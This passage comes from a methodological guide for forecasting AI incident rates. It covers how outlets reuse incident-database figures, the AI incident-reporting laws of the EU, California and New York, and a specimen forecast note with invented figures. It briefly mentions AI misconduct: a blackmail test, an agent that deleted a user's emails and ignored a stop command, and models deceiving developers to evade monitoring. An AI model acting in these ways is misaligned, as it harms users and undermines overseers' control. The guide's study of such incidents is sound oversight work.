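Other outlets reuse the index's figures. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) republishes the AIID series and repeats the warning about changing totals. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* links the rise to a "broader presence" of AI systems in real-world settings. Wider use is a plausible cause, but the counts alone can't distinguish it from greater press attention.

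The *World Disasters Report 2026* is less careful. Its chapter on harmful information includes a chart from the MIT tracker with a caption about how the severity of AI incidents has changed over time (Red Cross, 2026). The chart plots the number of incidents by type of risk, so a higher value means more records rather than worse harm. The chart carries no warnings about the data. *How is AI harming us?*, on the tracker's own site (MIT AI Risk Initiative), cautions that the underlying reports are voluntary and subject to sampling bias, and that trends are only "indicative".

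Time magazine used the same tracker and explained its limits much better. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, quotes AIID's editor, Daniel Atherton, as saying that the rise partly reflects greater media scrutiny, and adds that nobody had yet fully validated the tracker's labels. In the article's breakdown by type of harm, reports of malicious actors using AI grew eightfold from 2022, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025. Since the trends differ this much, a forecaster shouldn't apply the overall growth rate to loss of control.

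Neither the Red Cross nor Time mentions laboratory episodes alongside the counts. Forecasters using a figure from any of these publications should recount the database records for their own question.

### Mandatory reporting

New laws require some AI companies to report serious incidents to governments. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found such requirements only in the EU, California and New York. The table shows the requirements as of early December 2026.

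| Law | Who reports | Status | What the public will see |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | In application since August 2025 | No duty to publish reports |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | Originally due in August 2026; the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules in November 2025 | No duty to publish reports |
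| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | In force since January 2026 | An anonymised yearly summary, starting in January 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models, to the state | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Annual reports from a new oversight office |

The EU's two articles send reports to different bodies, and Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody is required to combine the reports. They also criticise the Act's definition of a serious incident for leaving out many harms that most people would consider serious. Because of the proposed delay, anyone who suspects that Article 73 has affected a count should first check when it began to apply to the systems in question.

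California's law gives developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also submit reports, and Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a confidential portal for both groups. The law exempts developers' reports from public-records requests (Counsel Stack). Johnson (2025) reports in CalMatters that the yearly summary won't identify the models involved.

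Under the law, a critical safety incident includes a developer losing control of a model if someone dies or is injured as a result. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe and didn't happen in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour. California's reports should therefore contain few experiments like Anthropic's blackmail test, but they will also leave out most everyday cases. For example, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails wouldn't qualify, because it injured nobody and ignoring a command to stop isn't deception.

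Each report to California must also state whether the incident was associated with a company's internal use of a model. This is closer to a setting field than anything in AIID or AIM, although internal use includes employees' ordinary work as well as tests. Separate totals for internal and external use in the yearly summary would help forecasters a great deal, but the law doesn't require them.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). Developers will have 72 hours to disclose an incident (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). With so little time, some of the first reports will probably contain mistakes about the cause. *What rules has New York placed on AI* (2025) describes the annual public reports required by the earlier version of the act, so their eventual content may differ.

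These laws could change the public databases even though the reports themselves stay confidential. Companies may announce incidents sooner because officials will know about them anyway, or their lawyers may advise them to disclose nothing beyond the required report. It is too early to know which effect will be larger, so forecasts for 2027 should use a wider range for the capture probability.

The yearly summaries may also distort the trend. Suppose a forecaster finds five severe events in the news in 2026 and five in 2027, and the state's summary for 2027 lists seven (all invented figures). Adding the two sources for 2027 would give 12, an apparent rise of 140 per cent. But because the summary is anonymised, the forecaster can't tell whether some of the seven were also in the news. The two sources could cover between seven and 12 events, and the real number might not have changed since 2026.

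The safest approach is to keep the news count and the official count as separate series. California's official count will cover the incidents its office has reviewed since the previous report, so an incident from November 2026 could appear in the following year's total.

### A specimen note

A forecast based on incident records should come with a short note that lets someone else repeat the work. The note should say how many recent months were left out to allow for late reports. The AI Incident Database has a page showing the gap between each incident and its first published report, which can help the forecaster choose that number.

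The following note is for the invented example in the previous section, in which 20 records over two years reduced to five events.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | How many times a year do AI agents evade their operators in ordinary use? |
| Source | AIID incident records; issues excluded |
| Export date | 1 December 2026 |
| Period | 1 September 2024 to 31 August 2026; later months left out because of reporting delays |
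| Search | All summaries read by hand; machine labels not used to exclude records |
| Coding rules | Two coders; ordinary use only; attempts count even without harm; unclear cases decided by a third person |
| Raw count | 20 records, or 10 a year |
| Removed | 10 records of laboratory episodes; 5 duplicates |
| Cleaned count | 5 events, or 2.5 a year |
| Capture probability | 0.25, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5 |
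| Exposure | No public figure for agent tasks; next year's use assumed equal to the two-year average |
| Estimated true rate | 10 events a year, with a range of about 1.6 to 58 |
| Chance of at least one event next month | 57 per cent, with a range of 12 to 99 per cent |
| Changes that could affect comparisons | California reporting from January 2026; New York from January 2027; new AIID guide from October 2026 |

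The range for the true rate combines uncertainty from having only five events with uncertainty about the capture probability. It runs from 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6 to 5.8 ÷ 0.1 = 58. Taking both extremes at once is deliberately cautious, but the range still depends on the assumption about exposure. If the use of agents doubles every year, next year's use will be about 2.7 times the two-year average, and the central estimate will rise from 10 events to about 27.

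To predict how many matching records AIID will add, the forecaster would instead start from the raw count of 10 a year. When updating the note, the forecaster should export the whole database again and recount the earlier period too, since editors may have added, merged or removed records from that period.
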